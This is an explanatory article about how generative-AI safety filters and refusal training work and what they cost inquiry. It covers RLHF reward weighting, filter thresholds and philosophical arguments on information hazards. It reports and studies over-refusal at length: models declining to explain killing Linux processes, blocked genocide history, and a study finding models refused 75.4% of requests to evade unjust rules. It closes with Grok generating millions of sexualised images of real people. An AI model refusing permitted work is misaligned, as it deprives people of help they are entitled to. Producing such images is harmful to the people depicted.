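# Safety filters in generative AI: the harm they prevent and the inquiry they block

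## How safety filters and refusal training work

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A model with only that training will continue a soup recipe and a poison recipe equally well, so the companies that offer these systems add safeguards against misuse. The two main safeguards are refusal training and safety filters. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. A safety filter is a separate program, called a classifier, that checks a request or an answer and can block it.

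Both also stop people who mean no harm. How often that happens, and who could change it, depends on mechanics that users rarely see.

### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a history teacher opens a homework app and types, "How did the organisers of the Rwandan genocide use the radio?" The small company behind the app rents its language model through a cloud provider, a firm such as Microsoft or Amazon that runs other developers' models on its own machines.

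The app first puts the question underneath a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the teacher never sees. These might tell the model to keep to school subjects. Clarivate, which sells research databases and library software, says in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that it similarly instructs its research tools not to answer questions such as which electric vehicle to buy.

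The prompt next goes through the input filter. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, classifiers rate each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or above. Microsoft's examples of medium violence include "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification", so the filter probably blocks the teacher's question before it reaches the model. The app then gets an error code, and the company behind the app decides what to show the teacher, which may be only a message that something went wrong.

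Suppose instead that the company has set the filter to block only high-severity text. Customers can generally do this themselves, though switching the filter off takes Microsoft's approval. The prompt now reaches the model, which may answer, decline, or answer in part, depending on its refusal training. An output filter then rates the response in the same categories. If the app shows words as the model produces them, the filter can cut the answer off partway. Otherwise, when the filter blocks a response, the app usually receives only a marker saying so, with no text. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error notice that the app's builder has to know to look for.

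Some model developers also run their own filters. Clarivate describes a developer-side layer that checks both the prompt and the draft answer before the application receives anything. So a single question may go through several filters run by different firms.

| Layer | Who sets it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Application builder | Narrow or steer the model's answers |
| Input and output filters | Cloud provider, model developer or both; the application builder can adjust some settings | Block the prompt or the answer |
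| Refusal training | Model developer | Make the model itself decline |

The company that builds an app can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, but a new prompt cannot undo the model developer's training. If a teacher complains to the app company, it may control only part of the problem.

### Refusal training and the weighted reward

Developers teach models to refuse largely by training them on example answers and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure.

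The developer first collects good answers to many requests, written by people or other models, and trains the model to reproduce them. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal, perhaps with a reason.

Then come comparisons. Human judges read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose only output is a score. The usual formula links the scores of answers A and B to the chance that a judge prefers A:

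P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of judges will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Without it, the algorithm tends to find text that scores well but is useless. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare fragments of words because of a quirk in the reward model.

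Safety complicates the scoring, because the most helpful answer is sometimes the one that the company wants withheld. Early chatbots had a single reward model for both concerns. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) recounts, later developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Some of them combined the two scores directly, and others used safety as a constraint, so that the model learns to be as helpful as it can while its average safety score stays above a floor. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the common weighted form:

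R = α × (helpfulness score) + (1 − α) × (safety score)

Here α is the weight on helpfulness, and Roitman puts its typical value between 0.6 and 0.8.

This example uses invented scores to illustrate the effect of the weight. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, since a malicious reader could also learn from it what to combine. A refusal that includes a poison helpline number scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety.

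| Weight on helpfulness (α) | Reward for the full answer | Reward for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Training favours the full answer at a weight of 0.8 and the refusal at 0.6, both within Roitman's typical range. It makes higher-scoring responses more likely across many thousands of requests, rather than choosing between responses to each one, and the resulting pattern carries over to new requests. The scores matter as much as the weight. If the safety model had given the full answer 0.6 instead of 0.3, training would have favoured that answer at every weight in the table.

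Experiments show that training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can make it less safe. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that halving the weight on harmful examples during training led the model to answer more harmless questions on most of the benchmarks, but lowered its scores on two safety tests from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) tested a wide range of weights on helpfulness and found that too much weight eroded safety over long conversations. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model trained with a separate penalty for refusing harmless requests. When that penalty weighed about as much as safety, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, and the final training setup gave safety far more weight.

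The trade-off between safety and false refusals, in which legitimate requests are declined or blocked, can vary with the training method. In *Revisiting Over-refusal*, a different method reduced false refusals by a similar amount overall and kept the two safety scores at 0.95 and 0.98. OpenAI has also changed how it rewards responses in training. Under the scheme in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), unsafe content gets no reward and an unhelpful reply gets little, which pushes the model towards safe partial answers.

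### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In 2023 some chatbots would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, even though "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program. Lambert quotes one reply in which the model declined to harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests. A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains a request for help and a wish to make a video, and a model that learns to refuse the whole sentence also learns to link those parts with refusal. To test this, the researchers had another model remove the harmful intent from the harmful requests in a training set. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for ways to open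 it legally. They then took an "uncensored" public version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), which refused no more than a fifth of the harmful requests on each of three tests. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the rewrites. When harmless examples received four-fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

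These were small models with crude training, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot refuses. They are good evidence for the mechanism, and so is the effect of the remedy. After training that included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples, the Llama model still refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. Using 248 harmless examples built from the rewrites cut that to 1%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one test from about 1% to 8%.

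The wording of refusals in the training data also affects what a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, noticed that most refusals in a common training set open with a stock apology and then give a reason. A version of Llama trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, much as it refused to explain how to blow up a house. Training on the reasons alone raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions it answered from 39% to 71% on one benchmark. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim argue that the model ties the apology to surface features such as "blow up" because the same apology follows every harmful request, whereas a reason has to name what is wrong with the particular request.

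Users in 2023 blamed the Linux refusals on "too much RLHF", but Lambert thinks the training methods and the developer's guidelines for selecting data together determined how much a model refused. He adds that system prompts contributed to the famous examples, that chat products often run separate filters as well, and that such refusals have become less prominent as companies have narrowed the range of harms they target. Kim and Kim's results fit his account, since false refusals appeared even though they used no reinforcement learning. Training methods can still contribute to the problem. Lambert lists excessive refusal among the signs of over-optimisation, where training pushes a model too far towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Hard optimisation will therefore exaggerate any tendency towards caution in the guidelines.

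Guidelines can also fail because they are vague. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's annotators relied on their own assumptions when instructions lacked detail. Some favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. The researchers broke the policy into small checkable statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or a judgemental remark. A language model grades replies against each statement, and a weighted sum of the grades is added to the helpfulness score. This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for training on human feedback.

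Outsiders can seldom check how much of a given refusal the company intended, because refusals come from the training examples and the make-up of those datasets remains largely secret, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues point out in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024).

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Reflection showed a model its written safety policy, had it reason through several answers to each request, and discarded those that helped with harm or refused something harmless. It then trained Beam on the remaining answers without showing it the policy. In each round, the team also looked for prompts that drew out harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the data. A stage of reinforcement learning followed. On Reflection's own test, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9%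 of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so both kinds of error remain common despite training against them. These figures depend on how hard the test questions are, so neither is a rate for everyday use.

### A filter's threshold and its two errors

A safety filter can make the same two errors in a simpler form. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, sometimes generated from written rules, to give each text a score. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that other companies can use, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* cautions that these scores are not probabilities. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a text.

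Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a threshold of 0.8.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (100) | 80 | 20 missed requests |
| Legitimate requests (9,900) | 99 false refusals | 9,801 |

This filter catches four-fifths of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the legitimate ones. Yet more than half of everything it blocks is legitimate, because legitimate requests are so much more common. If lowering the threshold to 0.5 made the filter catch 95 harmful requests and block 495 legitimate ones, it would stop 15 more harmful requests but wrongly block 396 more legitimate ones, about 26 for each additional harmful request stopped. A better classifier would improve this tradeoff, but with any given classifier, a lower threshold can only reduce missed harmful requests by increasing false refusals.

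The numbers in the table are invented, but Azure customers are familiar with the problem. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told one customer that the default medium thresholds can block legitimate inputs and suggested a custom filter.

Blocking the history teacher's question was a different sort of failure, because even a classifier that applied Microsoft's definitions perfectly would have done it. Those definitions rate neutral references to genocide as medium-severity violence, which the default setting blocks. The block is correct by Microsoft's labels but a false refusal given the teacher's purpose. Any published error rate therefore depends on who labelled the test data and what rules they used.

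### Harm in the output and harm through assistance

The number of false refusals worth accepting to stop one request depends on what that request would have led to. Some outputs are harmful in themselves. A sexualised image of a real person, made without consent, wrongs that person as soon as it circulates. Other content does harm only when someone acts on it. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, hurt no one until a reader with the materials, skill and intent follows them. Many requests for such content are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge is useful to a chemist or a safety inspector as well as an attacker.

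The usual lists of forbidden content include both harmful output and assistance with harmful acts, often side by side. Mu and colleagues used four policy areas in their experiments, including hate speech, which is mainly harmful as output, and criminal advice, which mainly assists harmful acts. Roitman likewise separates harmful content from dual-use capabilities, although his harmful content category also includes instructions for biological weapons.

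When the output itself is harmful, it contains most of the information a classifier needs, except for facts such as consent. It is harder to classify an answer that could help someone cause harm, because the classifier must predict from a few lines of text what an unknown person will do next and whether the answer would make any difference to it.

Microsoft's violence scale puts both neutral historical references to genocide and instructions for violent acts against people at medium severity. A developer who raises the filter's threshold so that a history teacher can get an answer about genocide also lets medium-rated instructions through, and has to rely on the model's refusal training to block them.

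### Limits of both safeguards

People can bypass both refusal training and filters. Roitman advises running several independent layers and continuing to watch for new attacks, since no combination of techniques gives complete protection.

Safeguards are even weaker for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters, and modified versions that have lost most of their refusals are openly available. Xue and colleagues started with two of these modified models, which failed to refuse between 78% and 91% of harmful requests on three tests before any new safety training. A developer that publishes its weights must therefore consider what the model would add to existing threats if the safeguards were removed. Reflection AI did this for Beam's release. It compared Beam's capabilities with those of similar open-weight models already available and concluded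 that Beam did not materially expand the threat.

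## The argument that filters impose epistemic costs

An epistemic cost is a loss to people's ability to learn, investigate or understand something, as distinct from lost time or money. Suppose a filter stops the history teacher from asking about radio in the Rwandan genocide. If the teacher finds the answer in a library book that evening, the teacher has lost only time. If the teacher gives the lesson without the answer, the class learns less than it would have, and that loss is an epistemic cost.

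Critics of strict safeguards think these costs are serious enough that companies should have to justify them. Their case is hard to make partly because many of the costs go unrecorded.

### Kinds of epistemic cost

A refusal is the easiest loss to notice, because the teacher knows the question went unanswered. An answer that omits information without saying so is worse in one respect, because it gives the teacher no reason to look for another. For example, the model might say that radio stations "spread hatred" but leave out how they organised the killing.

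People also decide not to ask some questions. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat this as a choice that refusals can influence. Using data from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, they model which system users prefer and whether users enter risky prompts at all. A company has no record of the questions people decided not to type, so its count of blocked requests leaves them out.

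Filters can also keep information from people who never used the AI system. *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI 'censorship'*, by the Leeds academics Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, describes researchers who tried to generate a conference poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The AI system flagged the word "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies". Had the researchers accepted the change, people who saw the poster would not have known its subject. Similar edits across enough posters, lesson plans and student essays make a subject, or the group of people it concerns, less visible.

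Finally, one firm's filter can block the same material in many places. Many apps use a cloud provider's default settings, so a teacher who gives up on one homework app may meet the same filter in the next, whereas a librarian who misjudges a book affects one library. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, told Green that heavily restricting chatbots harms the diversity of perspectives people can get from them. That harm is greatest when all chatbots have the same restrictions.

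### The premises

Historians, philosophers and computer scientists have each made parts of the case against strict safeguards. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. People increasingly inquire through generative AI.
2. Its safeguards block some legitimate inquiry.
3. The blocking falls unevenly, and mostly on sensitive subjects.
4. Other sources do not fully replace what people lose.
5. The people affected often cannot see or contest the decision.
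6. So a safeguard needs a justification proportionate to the loss it causes.

The first five are factual claims, and each could be true of some filters and false of others. The conclusion is a moral claim, and it follows only if we also assume that being able to find things out matters enough that anyone who obstructs it owes a reason.

### How much legitimate inquiry safeguards block

The first premise is partly a forecast. In *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*, Mchangama expects more and more of the information people rely on to pass through generative AI, because companies are building it into search engines, email and word processors. Someone using a search engine has not chosen to consult a language model and may not realise that one wrote the answer. But most people still have other sources, so the premise establishes that they are increasingly exposed to safeguards, not that they depend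 on them.

Defenders of filters may well be right that few sessions are affected, but a filter that interrupts few sessions overall can still block much of the work on a particular subject. Suppose that one session in 1,000 concerns mass atrocities and that a filter blocks half of those. The company can truthfully report that its filter interrupts 0.05% of sessions, which is 50,000 out of every 100 million, while a historian of genocide will find that it interrupts half of their sessions on the subject. The low overall rate is good evidence that the filter leaves the product usable for most people, but almost no evidence about how much it hinders the study of genocide.

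Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson support the second and third premises with incidents rather than rates. Besides the poster, they report that Google's Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi German document and returned a message that it could not complete the task. They concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much historical material the systems suppress. There is firmer evidence for other subjects. A library search tool blocked historical topics outright, and researchers have measured uneven refusal rates for political criticism and for text about social groups.

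A defender might say that the unevenness is deliberate, since sensitive subjects attract the harmful requests. That is a fair point about weapons chemistry, but it is less convincing for genocide, where the harmful requests are for incitement or praise and the legitimate ones are for history. Microsoft's violence scale gives even neutral history a medium rating, so it blocks text for its subject when it could try to block acts such as incitement or praise.

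For some policies, better engineering cannot make the second premise false, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. An exact guard would have to decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it, and for some policies no procedure can do this. One example is a ban on code that does a certain thing when run, because no algorithm can work out in advance what every possible program will do.

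Under such a policy, a guard must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add them as a list of exceptions and produce a guard that makes no mistakes, which cannot exist. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through therefore blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. The proof assumes a model that can produce any text of any length, and Amer and colleagues note that exact enforcement remains possible for outputs of bounded length. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use, and the infinitely many wrongly blocked texts might include none that anybody would ever want. The second premise therefore has to rest on observed errors. The theorem is mainly useful against a company or legislator who promises a perfectly strict filter that never blocks anything wrongly.

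### Blind refusal

Most tests of false refusal use requests that sound harmful but are not, such as questions about "killing" a Linux process. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines requests from people who do want to break a rule, but one that does not deserve obedience. A tenant might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a journalist might want to evade an authoritarian government's censors. The researchers use "blind refusal" to mean the habit of declining such requests regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

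The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule. In some, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. In others, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. A control group of requests involved fair rules that a model should not help anyone evade. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, churches and housing associations. Automated checks removed any case where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to decline. The team then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and had another model classify the replies without telling it which system had written them.

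The models declined to help with 75.4% of requests to evade bad rules. This includes sympathetic replies that suggested a lawyer or a formal complaint but left the user unable to do what they had asked about. Excluding requests that called for inherently dangerous knowledge, the models still declined 59.6%. They did distinguish somewhat between good and bad rules, helping with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of requests to evade good ones.

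The reply discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, but many of those replies still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning does not determine whether they help. The 57.5% is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the classifying model too readily counted replies as containing such discussion. The reviewers' judgments of whether a reply had helped closely matched the classifying model's.

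The same behaviour can be read more charitably, because the model has only the user's word. Every story in the dataset was clear enough for an impartial reader to side with the user at once. That makes for a clean experiment, but real tenants and employees leave things out. A reply that agrees the rule sounds unfair and then recommends a lawyer may be a sensible response to hearing one side. This defence is strongest where a lie would put somebody else at risk. It is much weaker for a club's absurd dress code, where helping a liar would do almost no damage. The high refusal rate in the cases without dangerous knowledge suggests that the models were not making that distinction.

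Making models generally more willing to help would not fix the problem. Grok 4, the most permissive system in the study, helped with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good ones. The GPT-5.4 models were less permissive and helped with at most 10.8% of requests to evade bad rules.

The study needs to be read with some care as evidence of an epistemic cost, because a person who asks how to get round a rule wants to do something, and a refusal hinders the plan as well as the inquiry. But knowing how to live under a bad rule is still knowledge, and the people who most need it often have the fewest other ways to get it.

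### Whether other sources fill the gap

The usual objection to this argument is that the information exists elsewhere. For a single well-documented fact, it usually does, and a block then delays the user by a few minutes. The objection is less convincing when the user needs help with their own material, such as the document that Gemini stopped digitising, because no website holds a transcription of it.

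Pattison and colleagues add that the information may not remain available elsewhere. Much practical advice about bad rules is in public forums such as Reddit, where each answered question stays up for the next reader. If people ask chatbots in private instead, the archive stops growing, and if the chatbot refuses to answer, nothing replaces the advice the forum would have gained. In the newsletter *Philosophy of Computing*, the researchers write that they "anticipate" a fall in forum traffic. Their experiment measured refusals, not forum traffic, so this part of the argument remains a prediction.

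The claim that the information exists elsewhere also creates a problem for defenders of filters. If a library can fully replace the chatbot for a teacher, it can probably do so for an attacker, and then the filter prevents very little. If the chatbot gives an attacker something a library cannot, such as quick selection and explanation of scattered material, then the filter takes that away from honest users too. Defenders need some reason why honest users can replace this help more easily than attackers can. One decent reason is that a doctoral student can ask a supervisor about a dangerous pathogen, while a would-be poisoner mostly cannot. But this does not cover the curious teenager or the independent researcher, who have no supervisor.

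Users can switch to another source only if they know that something is missing. The political scientist Phil Hackemann, quoted in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), points out that a system may decline to answer because its makers trained it to withhold information it has. To the user, this looks the same as a system lacking the information. The historians with the half-digitised document could not tell whether they had encountered a safeguard or a fault, and had no one to appeal to in either case.

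Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson want developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters. Developers will object that published criteria help attackers, which is true of exact thresholds and trigger phrases. But developers could tell users that a filter stopped the answer, which policy it applied, and where to complain, and an attacker would learn little more from this than from the failed request itself. Companies could therefore make the fifth premise false more easily than any of the others.

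*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes a further risk of concealment. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make bombs can also stop it from explaining a massacre that a government wants forgotten. Users who cannot see what a system withholds cannot tell when its owner starts using those techniques for political censorship.

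### Filters meant to help the inquirer

Some filters are meant to improve what people believe. Mchangama recounts that Google's open-weight model Gemma fabricated defamatory stories about the US senator Marsha Blackburn, and that Google withdrew consumer access to it the day after she complained at a hearing. A filter that caught these fabrications would have helped anyone trying to learn about her. Filters can therefore protect inquiry as well as obstruct it, and an account of their epistemic costs has to subtract the false beliefs they prevent.

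Withholding true or arguable material so that people reach better conclusions is what philosophers call epistemic paternalism. Unlike blocking a fabrication, it takes evidence away from people. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to benefit them epistemically. The standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past convictions from the jury because jurors tend to read too much into them.

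Whether a safeguard counts as epistemic paternalism depends on whom it is for.

| Safeguard | Whom it is meant to protect | Epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a misleading but real study from a user | The user, as someone forming beliefs | Yes |
| Withholding suicide methods from a user in crisis | The user's life | No, though it is paternalism of the ordinary sort |
| Withholding instructions for a weapon | Other people | No |

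Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, draws the same line for censors, who may act for an audience's epistemic good but may also act to prevent harm to third parties. The distinction matters because the best-known objections to paternalism do not touch a weapons filter. Telling its designers that adults can judge evidence for themselves misses their point. They may agree entirely, and worry about what a few of those adults will do with it. (The category itself is disputed: Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, argues that it is hard to see what makes it an epistemic phenomenon at all.)

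Simpson thinks a safeguard that really is paternalistic about belief will often fail by its own standard. He imagines someone at a library hiding a bad book on the Vietnam War from a novice about to browse the shelf. This helps if the novice wants only an accurate outline of the war. But interests shift as people read. The novice may move on to war photography or the battles their father fought in, and the bad book might have been a good introduction to those subjects. Evidence rules work in court because a jury's question is fixed in advance, but most questions people bring to a chatbot are not. A chatbot could at least ask users what they are looking for, while a filter that returns an error code cannot.

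Joshi's objection concerns evidence that matters for more than one question. In his example, Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth murdered Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. Peacock knows that Scarlett and Green had a bitter divorce, so Mustard hides the fact that Scarlett left the mansion that evening, in case Peacock concludes that Scarlett was the murderer. This works, but unlike Mustard, Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Peacock had also known that Scarlett left the mansion, Peacock would have realised that she was part of Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Joshi calls this sort of side effect an epistemic spillover.

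Joshi uses the example against paternalists, but the spillover does not depend on Mustard's motive. Peacock would still have missed the fraud if Mustard had hidden the sighting to protect Scarlett from a mob. A filter meant to protect third parties therefore avoids the charge of paternalism but still has this spillover. Amer and colleagues worry about a version of the spillover in which the withheld material is a safety warning or evidence that a policy is defective.

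### What a company owes the people who ask

Even if all five factual premises hold, a company can still say that it owes nobody its help, and that its chatbot doesn't have to answer every question any more than a bookshop has to stock every book.

This is a strong claim about legal rights, and in the United States it may be stronger than it looks. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' moderation guidelines as expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. The philosopher Étienne Brown thinks training a model to answer in certain ways is at least as expressive as those guidelines, though he doubts whether users take either as a message (*Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026). If he is right about the comparison and courts follow it, a model's refusals could count as the company's own protected speech.

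Brown focuses more on users. He imagines two laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example by giving detailed instructions for weapons. The other bans chatbots unless their developers can show that they are politically unbiased. Neither law stops users from saying anything, but either can take away some of their freedom as listeners. Freedom of expression commonly includes a right to receive information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects explicitly. American courts recognise a similar right. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which protected people's right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

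If the right requires governments to leave the flow of information alone, both of Brown's laws infringe it. But the right might require such laws if it gives governments a duty to keep citizens well informed. Brown does not choose between these readings, and he allows that safety may justify an infringement.

Either way, the argument applies first to governments. Article 10 protects against interference "by public authority", and a company that filters on its own initiative is not a public authority. The listener's right therefore does little to help the history teacher unless a law requires the filter.

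The better reply to the bookshop comparison is that the sixth premise is a demand for a reason in proportion to the loss, not a claim to a right to be helped. People reasonably expect such a reason even from institutions they have no legal claim against, such as a private university that closes a department. They expect it more as alternatives disappear, and would also expect it from a bookshop whose stock list determined what most other shops in town sold.

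In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Mills (2024) accepts that companies sometimes have a moral duty to install guardrails, meaning restrictions on functionality that prevent misuse, but denies that they should have unlimited authority to decide what misuse is. He sees only two good reasons for a guardrail: to prevent accidental misuse, and to prevent people, by proportionate means, from using a technology to violate others' rights. Beyond that, he considers other people's objectionable uses "one of the costs of liberty".

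This test quickly sorts many cases. A warning about which cleaning products not to mix guards against accidents, and a block on sexualised images of real people protects their rights. Refusing to discuss genocide because the subject might embarrass the company does neither. Blocking weapons instructions protects the rights of potential victims, but whether a particular filter is proportionate still depends on how much harm it prevents and how much inquiry it blocks.

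The test has a gap around suicide. A person who deliberately seeks a suicide method is neither misusing the chatbot by accident nor violating anyone else's rights, so Mills's two reasons, read strictly, give a company no ground to withhold the answer. Many people will conclude that the test needs a third reason, and adding concern for users in crisis would let some paternalism back in.

### The case for restriction

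Few people think that all knowledge should circulate. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks readers to imagine research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks even the firmest believers in free science might agree that nobody should do that research. A filter that blocked the recipe would impose an epistemic cost, but hardly anyone would object.

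*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can come from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or from a general idea, such as breeding bacteria for antibiotic resistance. A third type, the attention hazard, bears on the claim that the information exists elsewhere. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them useless, so pointing to the few that would work helps that person even if every detail is already in print.

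The idea of attention hazards helps defenders of filters explain how a filter can prevent harm even when the facts are public. A chatbot that ranks the published methods and explains the best one does the searching for the attacker. The same idea supports the critics' suspicion that filters hinder research, since honest researchers also want help picking the relevant items out of a large literature. The deciding factor is the size of the worst outcome. Bostrom argues that risks of human extinction can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely. By that reasoning, a slight reduction in the chance of an engineered pandemic could outweigh the frustration of a great many biology students. A proportionality test may therefore require strict filters for a few subjects.

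The same reasoning does not support strict filters in general, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He thinks that ignoring an information hazard is often the best response. Clumsy suppression can draw attention to the secret, as when Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban the dull memoir *Spycatcher* turned it into a bestseller. He observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also warns that restriction carries its own risk, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions could weaken them.

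Kitcher makes a different case for restraint, one concerned with the social effects of ideas. His target is research into whether some disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some valued role, and he sets out conditions under which scientists ought not to pursue it:

- If the results seem to favour the hypothesis, old prejudices revive. If they go against it, attitudes barely improve.
- A revival of the prejudice would make the group's lives worse, and the research offers no comparable prospect of making them better.
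- People consistently give the hypothesis more credence than the evidence warrants.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that careful methods would put the hypothesis at about 50%.
- The bias is so strong that most people will treat that 50% as near certainty.

When all of these hold, the group can expect only to lose. Kitcher suspects that some research on race and sex differences meets these conditions. He rejects the argument that people have a right to inquire even then, because the burdens of respecting a right should be shared fairly, and here they would fall on people who are already worse off.

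*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* argues that several of the premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino's view that open criticism within a community can overcome bias. If she is right, restraint removes the process that would correct that bias.

Even if Kitcher's argument succeeds, it gives limited support to filters. It concerns whether to conduct new research, while most chatbot users want to know about research that already exists. Kitcher also refuses to turn his moral conclusion into a ban. He says that if the research is forbidden, people will assume that everyone knows what it would show and that the authorities are hiding it. People may draw the same inference when a chatbot declines to discuss race and intelligence. When people ask why scientists should not simply investigate, Kitcher's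 answer is to explain the conditions, including the long record of inegalitarian findings that were later discredited. A model can give that explanation only if its filters let it respond to the question.

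## Grok's image editing before and after restrictions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. From late December 2025, users sent it a large number of requests to undress the people in other users' photographs, and Grok produced images for most of them. X then restricted image editing twice within a week. The episode offers a rare comparison of a popular tool with and without a block on harmful output, in this case images that themselves harm the people they show.

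### The surge and the two restrictions

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, as AI Forensics, a European non-profit, recounts in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and requests to put women in bikinis grew on X throughout December. Near the end of the month, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation.

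AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and found that plain instructions were enough to get these pictures. About 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to other people, so the edited picture often appeared directly beneath the original. In a one-day count cited by Fortune (2026), the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok produced roughly 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while five leading deepfake websites averaged 79.

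On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The limit depended on whether the user had paid, not on what they requested, so it was not a safety filter. It stopped free users from making even harmless edits and still let subscribers make harmful ones. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that day that Grok's separate app still made images for free. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X.

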